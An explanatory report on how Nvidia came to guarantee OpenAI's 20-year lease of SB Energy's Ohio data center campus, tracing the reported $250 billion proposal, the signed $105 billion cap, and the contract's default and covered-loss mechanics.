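# Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio data center lease, from the $250 billion proposal to the $105 billion contract

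## The Ohio campus and how a leased data center is paid for

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned complex of up to seventeen data center buildings at Piketon, in Pike County, southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build and own the complex and lease all of it for 20 years to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, will supply the computing equipment and has promised to cover part of SB Energy's loss if OpenAI stops paying. In July 2026, the press reported that Nvidia was in talks over a guarantee worth about $250 billion. The contract the companies signed in August covers a little over half of the campus and is capped at $105 billion.

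This promise is a guarantee, in which a third party agrees to pay if the party that owes the money does not. Parents sign guarantees for a student's first flat, and holding companies sign them for shops their subsidiaries rent. In Ohio, the guarantor, Nvidia, sells its products to the tenant, OpenAI, and the sums are far larger than in an ordinary lease. The reasons are who owns what at the site and the order in which the money for a leased building arrives.

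### The site and the parties

The campus includes part of the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium for American defense during the Cold War. The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site in 1952 for its power and water, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the transmission lines there have spare capacity today partly because the plant has closed. The US Department of Energy still controls the federal land. It had already listed the plant among 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. According to a Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet, the department leases land to an affiliate of SB Energy, and SB Energy pays to speed up the cleanup. Much of the campus will be outside the federal site. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice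 to the federal permitting council, describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land.

SB Energy is new to data centers. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, which builds and runs data centers. In June 2026 it had about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in operation and no working data center, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). SB Energy released that filing, the prospectus a company must submit before it first sells shares to the public, on September 1, as BNN Bloomberg reported that day in *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). The company has since considered delaying the sale until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later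 for an IPO*.

SB Energy's customers and suppliers are also its investors. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI. To win OpenAI as a tenant, SB Energy gave it warrants, which are rights to acquire shares later on set terms. The warrants were worth about $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to 李's Chinese-language account of the draft prospectus, *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. As part of the August agreement, Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares at 10% below the offering price and committed to buy $1.5 billion more at the full price when SB Energy goes public.

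In the passage of its prospectus that Renaissance Capital reproduces, SB Energy names only two data center customers, SoftBank and OpenAI, and both own stakes in SB Energy. Lenders therefore cannot count on rent from unrelated tenants to support the business if OpenAI does not pay.

### Ten gigawatts of generation, eight of computing

The American and Japanese governments were involved in the project before Nvidia was. On March 20, 2026, the Departments of Energy and Commerce announced a partnership with SoftBank and AEP Ohio, the local electric utility. SB Energy would develop 10 gigawatts of new generation, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas, to power what *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) called a 10-gigawatt data center. Japan was to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, out of the $550 billion it had agreed to invest in the United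 States under a trade deal. Bloomberg reported in *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026) that a gigawatt is roughly the output of one traditional nuclear reactor and that the gas complex would be the largest in the country.

SB Energy also agreed to pay the $4.2 billion cost of new transmission, including 765-kilovolt lines and four substations, so that AEP Ohio's other customers would not have to.

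Funding for the gas plants is less settled than it sounded in the March announcement. SB Energy told the permitting council that the Commerce Department had awarded the funding, but it told investors in its prospectus that it has signed no agreement with any government body on funding or building the plants. It also does not expect to own or operate them; they would belong to a vehicle of the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. The prospectus deserves more weight because a company is legally accountable to investors for what it says there. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to step back from reservations of power equipment, although SB Energy still reports access to the turbines it needs.

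The 10-gigawatt figure from March and the 8-gigawatt figure in later announcements describe the same campus. A data center's computers use only part of the electricity it needs. Some goes to cooling, some is lost in transformers and other equipment, and operators keep a margin in reserve. The industry therefore measures the power available to the computers separately, in IT gigawatts. NVIDIA (2026) gives the Ohio site's capacity as 8 IT gigawatts, supplied by at least 10 gigawatts of generation. OpenAI's leases and Nvidia's guarantee are both measured in IT gigawatts. The guarantee covers the first 4.25, and Nvidia has an option on the other 3.75.

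OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over AEP's existing power lines, and the rest in stages through 2032. The later stages need new power plants and new lines. AEP said in its own statement on the project that power would begin to flow to the site in 2029. Cape Fear Advisors examined satellite images from late October and early November 2026 and found cleared land near the first two building plots but no foundations.

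### What the $500 billion would buy

The figure usually given for the campus's cost comes from SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, who said in March that the investment "starts at $500 billion" and might reach $1 trillion. Tech Jack Solutions rightly classes this as an aspiration, since nobody had committed that much money. SB Energy has since published its own cost estimate, which makes it possible to work out roughly how the sum would be divided.

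Developers separate a data center into two parts. "Land, power and shell" covers the site, the electricity supply and the buildings, with their cooling and wiring but no computers. The other part is the chips and the servers that hold them. SB Energy builds everything up to and including the racks, and its customers bring the servers and chips. It expects to spend $173 billion on all its contracted data centers, which total 8.8 IT gigawatts, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the November filing. That is nearly $20 billion per IT gigawatt. At that average, the 8 IT gigawatts in Ohio would cost about $157 billion.

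| Part of the campus | Rough cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $157 billion | SB Energy, mostly with borrowed money |
| Gas plants | $33 billion | The planned US-Japanese vehicle |
| Transmission lines and substations | $4 billion | SB Energy; AEP Ohio is its partner in building them |
| Servers and chips | $305 billion (the remainder) | OpenAI |

Land, power and shell would then account for about $195 billion, or 39 percent of the total. This figure is rough because the Texas sites may cost more or less per gigawatt than Ohio, and SB Energy's estimate may already include the transmission work. The proportion is still plausible, since physical and electrical infrastructure usually makes up 30 to 50 percent of a data center's capital cost, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum by lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina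 and colleagues, 2026).

Son's total fits the going rates much less well. The same lawyers estimate that an AI data center with its chips and servers costs between $21 million and $31 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $14 million for just the shell. At the top rate, 8,000 megawatts would cost $248 billion, half of Son's figure. Newer equipment may cost more, or Son may have included more than one generation of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of upgrading the site repeatedly, and the lawyers estimate that chips last about seven years, while some others estimate as few as three. This makes the $305 billion for chips the least reliable number in the table.

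The difference in lifespan also explains why the buildings and the chips have different owners. Buildings and power lines last for decades, so a lender can wait 20 years for rent to repay the loan, but few lenders would wait that long on a loan for chips. Nvidia's guarantee applies only to the landlord's part of the project, which is the land, power and shell. OpenAI has to fund the chips separately.

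Local government would also give up real property tax on each building for 15 years under the draft terms in Pike County (2026). SB Energy and its partners would instead make payments totaling $1.5 billion if all seventeen buildings are built. Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the county commissioners approved the non-binding document on the day it was finished.

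### From a signed lease to long-term debt

SB Energy had just under $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September 2026, which is not enough to pay for the Ohio buildings. Most landlords in its position could not pay for them with their own cash either. SB Energy can instead borrow against rent that a tenant has promised to pay.

Lenders therefore assess the tenant before the building. Kohli and colleagues reduce data center finance to who pays the rent and how reliably. Lenders judge this by the tenant's credit rating, a grade from an agency such as Moody's or S&P for how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. Ratings of BBB- or Baa3 and above count as investment grade. Many lenders and bond investors require that level, some because their own rules limit how much lower-rated debt they can hold. The easiest tenants to lend against are the hyperscalers, the big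 cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google. They usually have high ratings and sign long leases, and they often pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

Once the lease is signed, the landlord borrows. SB Energy expects about $430 billion of income from its data center contracts, roughly two and a half times what it expects to spend on building the data centers. The difference has to cover interest and running costs as well as profit. Developers commonly borrow through project finance, in which one project's income repays the loan and that project's assets secure it. The lenders have little or no claim on the developer's owner. If the Ohio campus were financed purely this way and the rent stopped, the lenders could claim only the leases and the buildings, not SoftBank's other holdings. Lenders therefore care a great deal about the tenant's ability to pay.

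The next stage, construction, is the most dangerous for a lender because money goes out for years and none comes in. Completion risk is the chance that a building is late, over budget or never finished, so that rent does not start. In Ohio, the landlord's side bears this risk. OpenAI (2026) said it will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and its leases let it terminate if SB Energy misses certain milestones. Kohli and colleagues warn that a guarantee tied to a lease may never take effect if the lease does not, so delay can also leave lenders without the protection they thought they had. Some lenders ask the developer's parent for a separate completion guarantee, a promise to see the building finished. SB Energy has one from its parent for a project due within a year.

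Rent starts when the tenant takes over a finished building. OpenAI signed seventeen separate leases in Ohio, so the campus can go through these stages one building at a time, and OpenAI can start paying rent on the first building before construction begins on the last.

Once a building is open and the tenant is paying rent, the landlord refinances by repaying the construction loan with long-term debt, such as bonds sold to insurers and pension funds. These investors accept a lower return because they don't bear the risk that the building won't be finished. But they reassess the tenant, and if its credit has weakened, the landlord may have to pay more for the new debt or may not find any. A construction lender who expects to be repaid from the refinancing therefore has to judge what other investors will think of the tenant several years from now.

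OpenAI is a hard tenant to judge on those terms because it plans to pay its rent from the growth of its business and from capital it has yet to raise from investors. When a tenant lacks an investment-grade rating, lenders have two main protections, according to Kohli and colleagues. They can rely on what the building would earn from another tenant, which is uncertain for a site designed around one customer's needs, or they can ask a stronger company for a guarantee. SB Energy acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends largely on Nvidia's guarantee, 李 reported.

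### Timeline, March to November 2026

- March 20: The Departments of Energy and Commerce announce the campus with SoftBank and AEP Ohio.
- July: News outlets report talks over an Nvidia guarantee of about $250 billion.
- August 17: Nvidia, OpenAI and SB Energy announce the 20-year lease and Nvidia's guarantee for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts, with a cap of $105 billion.
- September 1: SB Energy publicly files for a US stock market listing.
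- November 18: Pike County's commissioners approve a non-binding term sheet for the campus.
- November 19: SB Energy amends its filing and adds third-quarter results.

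## The July 2026 proposal to guarantee $250 billion

The plan for Nvidia to guarantee OpenAI's rent became public on June 9, 2026, more than two months before anyone signed a contract. The Information reported that day that OpenAI was in talks to lease the whole Ohio campus, citing two people with direct knowledge. Reuters summarized the story but could not verify it (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*). Under the reported terms, OpenAI would sign a 20-year lease, control the equipment and start paying once the site was operating. Nvidia would supply the hardware and guarantee both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing.

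A guarantee of the lease would have protected the landlord if OpenAI missed its rent, while a guarantee of SB Energy's financing would have protected the lenders. Depending on the wording of the financing guarantee, the lenders might have been able to claim on it even if OpenAI had paid everything it owed, for example if a building ran over budget and SB Energy ran out of money. Nvidia could therefore have taken on completion risk as well as the risk that OpenAI would default. The lease would be OpenAI's largest infrastructure commitment so far, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet, and Nvidia would back the bill*, and Nvidia had never given a guarantee on this scale.

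### The figure of $250 billion

The June accounts gave no amount for the guarantee. The Wall Street Journal published one on Sunday, July 26, again citing unnamed sources. Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion to cover the data center lease and the construction debt, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Under a separate negotiation, Nvidia might also finance up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases.

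Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* reported that the parties had not settled the terms and that the talks could still collapse. Neither company confirmed the story, and the fee Nvidia would charge was not public, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing*. The contract the companies signed in August showed that the talks were real, but the $250 billion figure still rests on unnamed sources.

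SB Energy would have borrowed from lenders other than Nvidia, and Nvidia would have paid only if OpenAI or the project fell short. Some coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026), called the $250 billion a loan, but it would not have been a loan from Nvidia.

The press accounts do not divide the $250 billion between the lease and the debt. The two overlap because any rent Nvidia covered would go toward repaying the loan. By SB Energy's later estimates, the Ohio buildings would cost about $157 billion and, at the company's average income per gigawatt, bring in about $390 billion over the life of the contracts. A $250 billion guarantee would have exceeded the cost of construction and covered nearly two-thirds of the income.

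In September 2025, before the guarantee was proposed, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Talks on the investment stalled after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Nvidia has since invested $30 billion. Unlike an investment, a guarantee requires no cash at the start.

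OpenAI wanted the site because it would be the first data center the company leased directly. Until then, OpenAI had bought computing capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which lease or own the buildings. A direct lease would give OpenAI control of its equipment, but OpenAI would have to satisfy the landlord's lenders itself.

### Why OpenAI's promise was not enough

OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, and its results suggest that it would struggle to get one. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the most recent quarterly figures, which come from press reports on what OpenAI told investors in November.

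| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out employees' pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that Landymore (2026) cites in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

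These numbers could partly reassure a lender, because revenue had almost tripled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and was growing faster than the loss. But annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a year, then stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below OpenAI's own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal's sources attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

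The autumn figures, which nobody negotiating in July had seen, show the risk a landlord faced. One disappointing model was apparently enough to interrupt the growth from which OpenAI expects to pay its rent.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, while The Information reported that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. If the whole $130 billion is available to spend and the rate does not change, the money will last a little under three years, until late 2029. The first Ohio building is due in 2028 and the last in 2032, so OpenAI would need either new investment or much smaller losses before most of the campus had opened. Raising money has become harder. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, and it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target and the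 valuation it sought.

The rent would be modest at first. If SB Energy's contracts all run for 20 years, as the Ohio leases do, its expected income is about $2.4 billion a year for each IT gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about $2 billion a year for the first 800 megawatts and nearly $20 billion for the full campus. The larger figure is about two-fifths of OpenAI's current annualized revenue, and it excludes chips and staff. OpenAI has also made large commitments elsewhere. In July, it expected to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, up from the $600 billion it had projected earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware.

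Twenty years is also a long time compared with OpenAI's history as a business. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and its annualized revenue was only about $6 billion in 2024. A lease on a building that opens in 2032 would run until 2052, and OpenAI would have to keep its customers against strong competitors throughout. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, overtook it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and took in about $17 billion in the third, although the two companies count sales through partners differently.

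Shareholders can accept such risks because their shares might be worth many times more if OpenAI succeeds. A lender to SB Energy would get back only its money and interest, however large OpenAI became, so it would have to give more weight to the chance of a default than to the size of a possible success.

Lenders and rating agencies were already cautious about OpenAI that month. On July 12, S&P cut the credit rating of Oracle, the software and cloud company, to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk. *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, a Chinese-language article by 董, reports that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted business. If OpenAI got into trouble, Oracle could be left with data centers it couldn't fill. The same article reports that SoftBank had to reduce a planned loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion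 to $6 billion because lenders found it hard to value shares that weren't publicly traded. Lenders who hesitated over that loan were unlikely to finance a campus costing many times as much with only OpenAI's promise to pay.

### Who else could have guaranteed the lease

The press accounts do not mention anyone approaching a guarantor other than Nvidia. The alternatives can still be compared by whether the guarantor is financially strong enough to satisfy lenders and whether it would remain strong if OpenAI failed.

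SoftBank was the natural candidate because it controls SB Energy, but S&P rated it BB+, one step below investment grade. S&P confirmed that rating in mid-July, ten days before the Journal's story, while raising its outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). Lenders whose rules require an investment-grade guarantor could not have accepted SoftBank's guarantee. A $250 billion guarantee would also have been almost twice SoftBank's existing debt of more than $130 billion.

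SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its guarantee would have carried what bankers call wrong-way risk even if SoftBank had a better rating. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, OpenAI's shares would probably have lost much of their value already, and SoftBank would be poorer just as the landlord's lenders asked it to pay.

The price of insuring SoftBank's debt has since risen, as this would predict. Investors buy that insurance through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The annual price for SoftBank passed 5 percent of the insured amount on November 25 and reached about 5.85 percent on December 5, the highest since August 2009, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026). The article, from a Chinese news site, names OpenAI's stalled revenue as the main cause. It also quotes a fund manager who pointed to the delay in OpenAI's listing and to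 political opposition to data centers, so the rise did not reflect OpenAI's sales alone. Even so, a guarantee from SoftBank is of limited use to a lender if SoftBank's own credit weakens on bad news about OpenAI, the tenant.

OpenAI could instead have offered its own security. Commercial tenants often pay a deposit or provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the landlord on demand. The only available comparison for the size of such a deposit is Nvidia's smaller lease guarantees, which are backed by money that a third party holds in escrow. Tom's Hardware reported that by the spring of 2026, Nvidia's guarantees were capped at $3.5 billion in total, with $712 million, or about 20 percent, in escrow. The proportion had been about 55 percent for the first of those guarantees.

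A deposit on $250 billion would be about $51 billion at the lower proportion and about $137 billion at the higher one. The higher figure is more than OpenAI's reserve. Even the lower one would lock up more cash than OpenAI expects to use this year, while it also has to buy the chips. A letter of credit would not have avoided the problem, because a bank that takes on the risk of an unrated tenant usually asks for cash or other assets as security.

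Banks and insurers could also have sold a guarantee, but they would have had to base the fee on the risk that OpenAI would default, because they would have had no other reason to want the campus built. At the December price of insuring SoftBank's debt, a full $250 billion guarantee would cost about $14.6 billion a year, approaching the rent on the whole campus. The comparison is loose, since markets were calmer in July and the amount at risk would shrink as OpenAI paid its rent. But even at a third of that price, OpenAI would pay nearly $5 billion a year. A group of banks could share the risk, though each would still need to be paid for its part.

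Government support for the project went to electricity. Japan's money was meant for the gas plants, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, controlled who would receive the power. Neither government is known to have offered to guarantee the rent. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all recently spoken to Lutnick about the site's power, so the US government had little need to rescue any one tenant.

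SB Energy could have looked for a tenant that needed no guarantor. Microsoft and Google have strong credit ratings, although neither is known to have offered to lease the campus. But SB Energy's owners, who included SoftBank and OpenAI, had reasons to prefer OpenAI. SB Energy therefore needed a guarantee partly because of a choice of tenant that its owners would have found hard to change.

### Why a chip supplier would agree

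Nvidia had two advantages over a bank. It was rich, and it would sell the equipment that went into the buildings.

In fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, Nvidia made a profit of $117 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, and it finished the year with $62.6 billion in cash and marketable securities. The proposed $250 billion guarantee was about four times those holdings, more than two years of profit, and about 71 times the cap on all the lease guarantees Nvidia had disclosed. Nvidia's ability to pay would have depended on timing. It could have afforded $250 billion spread evenly over 20 years, which comes to $12.5 billion a year, or around 11 percent of its fiscal 2026 profit. If the terms had let lenders demand the full sum at once after a default, Nvidia would have had to borrow heavily or sell assets.

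Nvidia also faces wrong-way risk, because OpenAI is an important customer and its collapse would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. But Nvidia's finances are less closely tied to OpenAI than SoftBank's are. Nvidia also sells to the large cloud companies, which can usually pay for their own data centers, so it could expect income from them even if OpenAI defaulted.

Nvidia set out its reasons on August 17, the day it signed the smaller deal. Its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that large cloud companies and other investment-grade businesses can obtain land, power and building shells for themselves, but that leading AI laboratories often cannot. Even if their sales are rising quickly, their finances and credit history are too weak for them to sign for a building that will last for decades. The resulting shortage of suitable sites limits how many chips Nvidia can sell them.

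On this account, the guarantee resembles the money Nvidia commits early to its own suppliers to secure scarce memory or manufacturing capacity. In return, the site would use only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 IT gigawatts could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and it expects to replace the equipment several times over 20 years. Nvidia says another of its customers could use the capacity if OpenAI left. A bank making the same promise would receive only a fee and would know far fewer companies that might want an empty data center.

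This is a seller's case for its own deal, but it explains why Nvidia would accept a risk that a bank would charge heavily for. It depends on the claim that the laboratories' growth is limited by a shortage of computing power rather than of customers. OpenAI's results in October and November cast some doubt on that claim. According to Landymore, people inside the company attributed the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending, which more data centers would not fix. But two months of results after the release of an unpopular model are weak evidence about the next 20 years, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter.

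Nvidia had already guaranteed smaller leases for some neoclouds, young companies that rent out computing power, and had received warrants in exchange for some of those guarantees. *Nvidia*, a note by the investment research firm Morningstar, mentions agreements with two neoclouds, Sharon AI and Firmus, that give Nvidia part of their revenue. In its first lease guarantee, capped at $860 million, Nvidia kept the right to take over the lease or sublet the space if the customer failed. Tom's Hardware doubted that either remedy would work as well for a 10-gigawatt campus. Nvidia might find a use for one modest building, but few companies could take over a site as large as the one in Ohio.

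When the talks first became public, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that once a chip supplier guarantees both the lease and the developer's financing, the two companies change from vendor and customer to "a sponsor and a tenant" (Network World, *OpenAI weighs Nvidia-backed lease for 10 GW Ohio data center campus*, 2026).

### The market's reaction and the smaller August figure

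Nvidia's shares had closed at $206.84 on Friday. On Monday, July 27, when shareholders had their first chance to respond, the shares fell 4.99 percent to $196.51, according to HDFC SKY's *Nvidia Shares Slide Nearly 5% as WSJ Reports $250-bn OpenAI Financing Talks* (2026). Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion at the time, so the fall erased roughly $250 billion of market value.

It is a coincidence that this matched the size of the guarantee. A guarantor rarely loses the full amount it promises, and the talks might have ended without a deal. Investors may have worried that if Nvidia's best-known customer could not lease a building without its help, some of the demand for its chips might depend on Nvidia's own support. Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against the shares, made a similar criticism that weekend. Morningstar also linked the fall to fears of circular financing, though it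 only presumed that the Journal's story was the cause. It kept its fair value estimate for the shares at $280.

The bond market's response is more informative about the guarantee, because bondholders care mainly about whether Nvidia can pay its debts. The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds had its largest rise within a single day since active trading began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia also announced an investment in another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, that Monday, so the Ohio talks were not the only news. But the proposed $250 billion guarantee gave bondholders reason for concern, because it would remain among Nvidia's obligations for years even if OpenAI never missed a payment.

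On August 14, the Journal reported, again citing unnamed people, that Nvidia had scaled back the plan after investors raised concerns about its exposure. Nvidia now expected to guarantee less than $120 billion at first, according to Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026). The guarantee would cover only a first phase, meaning half of the campus and not just the 800 megawatts due in 2028. Nvidia would decide about the rest later, and OpenAI was still negotiating a binding lease for the whole site.

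Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, concludes that the guarantee fell because Nvidia's share price did. This fits the order of events and the explanation the Journal's sources gave. However, the change was smaller than the headline figures suggest. Nvidia halved the amount of computing it would stand behind, and the guarantee shrank by a little over half, so the amount per IT gigawatt fell only from about $31 billion to just under $30 billion. Nvidia mainly gained time to see whether OpenAI filled and paid for the first buildings before it promised anything for the others.

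Nvidia was also looking for others to finance the chips. On August 10, it announced a partnership with six large financial institutions that aimed to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The Journal reported separate financing of up to $350 billion for OpenAI's chips, which was still under discussion. Dina describes it as money that Nvidia would help arrange but not guarantee outright.

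The companies signed the contract on August 17, capping Nvidia's potential payments at $105 billion. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) compares that cap directly with the July figure, although the July proposal covered the whole campus and the contract covers 4.25 of its 8 IT gigawatts. The cap is about $25 billion per IT gigawatt, a fifth less than in the July proposal.

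## The contract signed in August 2026

Nvidia disclosed the signed deal in a short regulatory filing on August 17. Nine days later, it attached the contract to its quarterly report under the title "Form of Residual Value Guaranty". A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset or lease will be worth at least a set amount. If it is worth less, the guarantor pays only the difference. The published version is a template, with blanks for the date and the landlord's name. Nvidia gives a separate guarantee on these terms for each lease it supports.

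US securities rules let companies withhold contract terms that they consider immaterial and keep confidential. Nvidia withheld most of the numbers, including the formula for its payment, the time it has to respond to a default and the credit rating that would release it from the guarantee, and it left out the schedule of guaranteed amounts. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a briefing for large investors, predicted on August 18 that the quarterly report would disclose the amounts and the rating, which it called the whole risk. Since Nvidia published neither, outsiders can see how the guarantee works but cannot calculate what a particular default would cost.

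The landlord is a company in SB Energy's group. A related company will buy electricity for the site and promise the grid company that certain transmission upgrades will be finished. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and its parent guarantees everything the tenant owes under the lease. SB Energy has two guarantees, one from OpenAI's side and one from Nvidia.

Under the contract, the landlord and the power company agreed to sign their own agreements "if and only if" Nvidia delivered its guarantee, so SB Energy would not lease these buildings to OpenAI on OpenAI's credit alone.

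### When each guarantee takes effect

Each guarantee takes effect on the day its lease begins, with an exception that Nvidia redacted. Nvidia expects construction of the first 4.25 IT gigawatts to proceed in nine phases. It expects the first phase to finish in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029, and the last to enter service in 2030. The amount Nvidia guarantees will grow as the phases open.

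Each phase is probably one building. Nine equal phases would have about 0.47 IT gigawatts each, the same as the average for the seventeen buildings planned for the full 8 IT gigawatts. If so, Nvidia has guaranteed the leases on nine buildings, and OpenAI has leased the other eight without Nvidia's support.

To collect the main payment under the guarantee, SB Energy needs an open lease and a building that meets its ready-for-service conditions. These conditions, set out in the lease and an attached construction agreement, determine whether a tenant can start using the building. Nvidia did not publish them. It also redacted the procedure the parties follow if SB Energy disputes Nvidia's decision that a building has failed them.

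The contract seems to cover the case where OpenAI's lease ends before a building is ready. The parties would then apply the ready-for-service tests as though the lease were still in effect and Nvidia were the tenant. SB Energy could apparently finish the building, show that it passed and call on Nvidia's guarantee. But the redacted exception to the starting date may limit this, and lenders who fund the construction would need to know how.

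The contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS stands for ready for service), a further hint that Nvidia and SB Energy negotiated over unfinished buildings. Nvidia redacted what goes into the payment, and the term appears in no legible clause, so it is impossible to tell who would pay it or when. If SB Energy decides that finishing a building no longer makes commercial sense, it and Nvidia may agree to abandon the work, which ends that building's guarantee.

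### What counts as a default

Nvidia can be required to pay only if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent or fails to pay certain costs due under the lease. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it. If OpenAI paid a month late and SB Energy chose not to end the lease, Nvidia would owe nothing. Nvidia would also owe nothing if OpenAI broke another term of the lease, such as a duty to maintain the building, unless that led to one of those two defaults.

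After a missed payment, the process runs as follows:

1. SB Energy notifies Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf but does not have to.
2. If nobody pays within the time the lease allows, the missed payment becomes a "Monetary Default".
3. If SB Energy can and does intend to end the lease, it sends Nvidia a second notice.
4. Nvidia checks that the conditions for a claim exist. It has to pay some costs while it does so, but it redacted which costs and how long it has.
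5. Before that period ends, Nvidia chooses what should happen to the lease.

An insolvency starts the process at the third step. SB Energy may not pursue OpenAI before sending the second notice, or end the lease before Nvidia has had its time to choose. Nvidia can therefore keep a lease in force by taking it over instead of paying for its loss.

Before SB Energy can turn to Nvidia for continuing costs, it must draw on OpenAI's security deposit, whose size is not public, and on a debt service reserve account, which holds money set aside for loan payments. SB Energy must also cover any remaining costs from its own funds for an initial period, whose length is redacted. Nvidia becomes responsible only after that period, although it has separate duties to pay while it verifies the default or delays its choice.

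SB Energy also has to pursue OpenAI's parent and claim on the tenant's insurance for lost rent while it enforces Nvidia's guarantee, but it does not have to finish either effort first. A bankruptcy can take years, so a guarantee that paid only afterward would do little for a landlord with loan payments due every few months.

### The guaranteed minimum value and the covered loss

Nvidia's main payment depends on the guaranteed minimum value, the amount against which the parties measure the shortfall on a lease. The missing schedule sets how this value changes over time for each lease. The values cover the costs of the data center itself, power and transmission, but not OpenAI's chips. Nvidia expects the amount it guarantees on each phase to fall over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent.

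The contract calls the shortfall the "Covered Loss Amount". Its formula is redacted, but Universal Asset Owners quotes the description in Nvidia's August 17 filing. Nvidia generally owes the difference between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale. If SB Energy recovers at least the minimum, the covered loss is zero.

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI stops paying for one building, SB Energy moves to end the lease, and the guaranteed minimum value at that point is $12 billion. That figure is realistic because $105 billion divided equally among nine phases is about $11.7 billion. Nvidia asks SB Energy to relet the building (lease it to a new tenant).

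| Value of the new lease | Nvidia's payment | SB Energy's total |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |
| $7 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| Nothing | $12 billion | $12 billion |

SB Energy ends up with $12 billion of value in each case, but rent from a new lease would come in over many years, while Nvidia would have to pay the covered loss as a lump sum.

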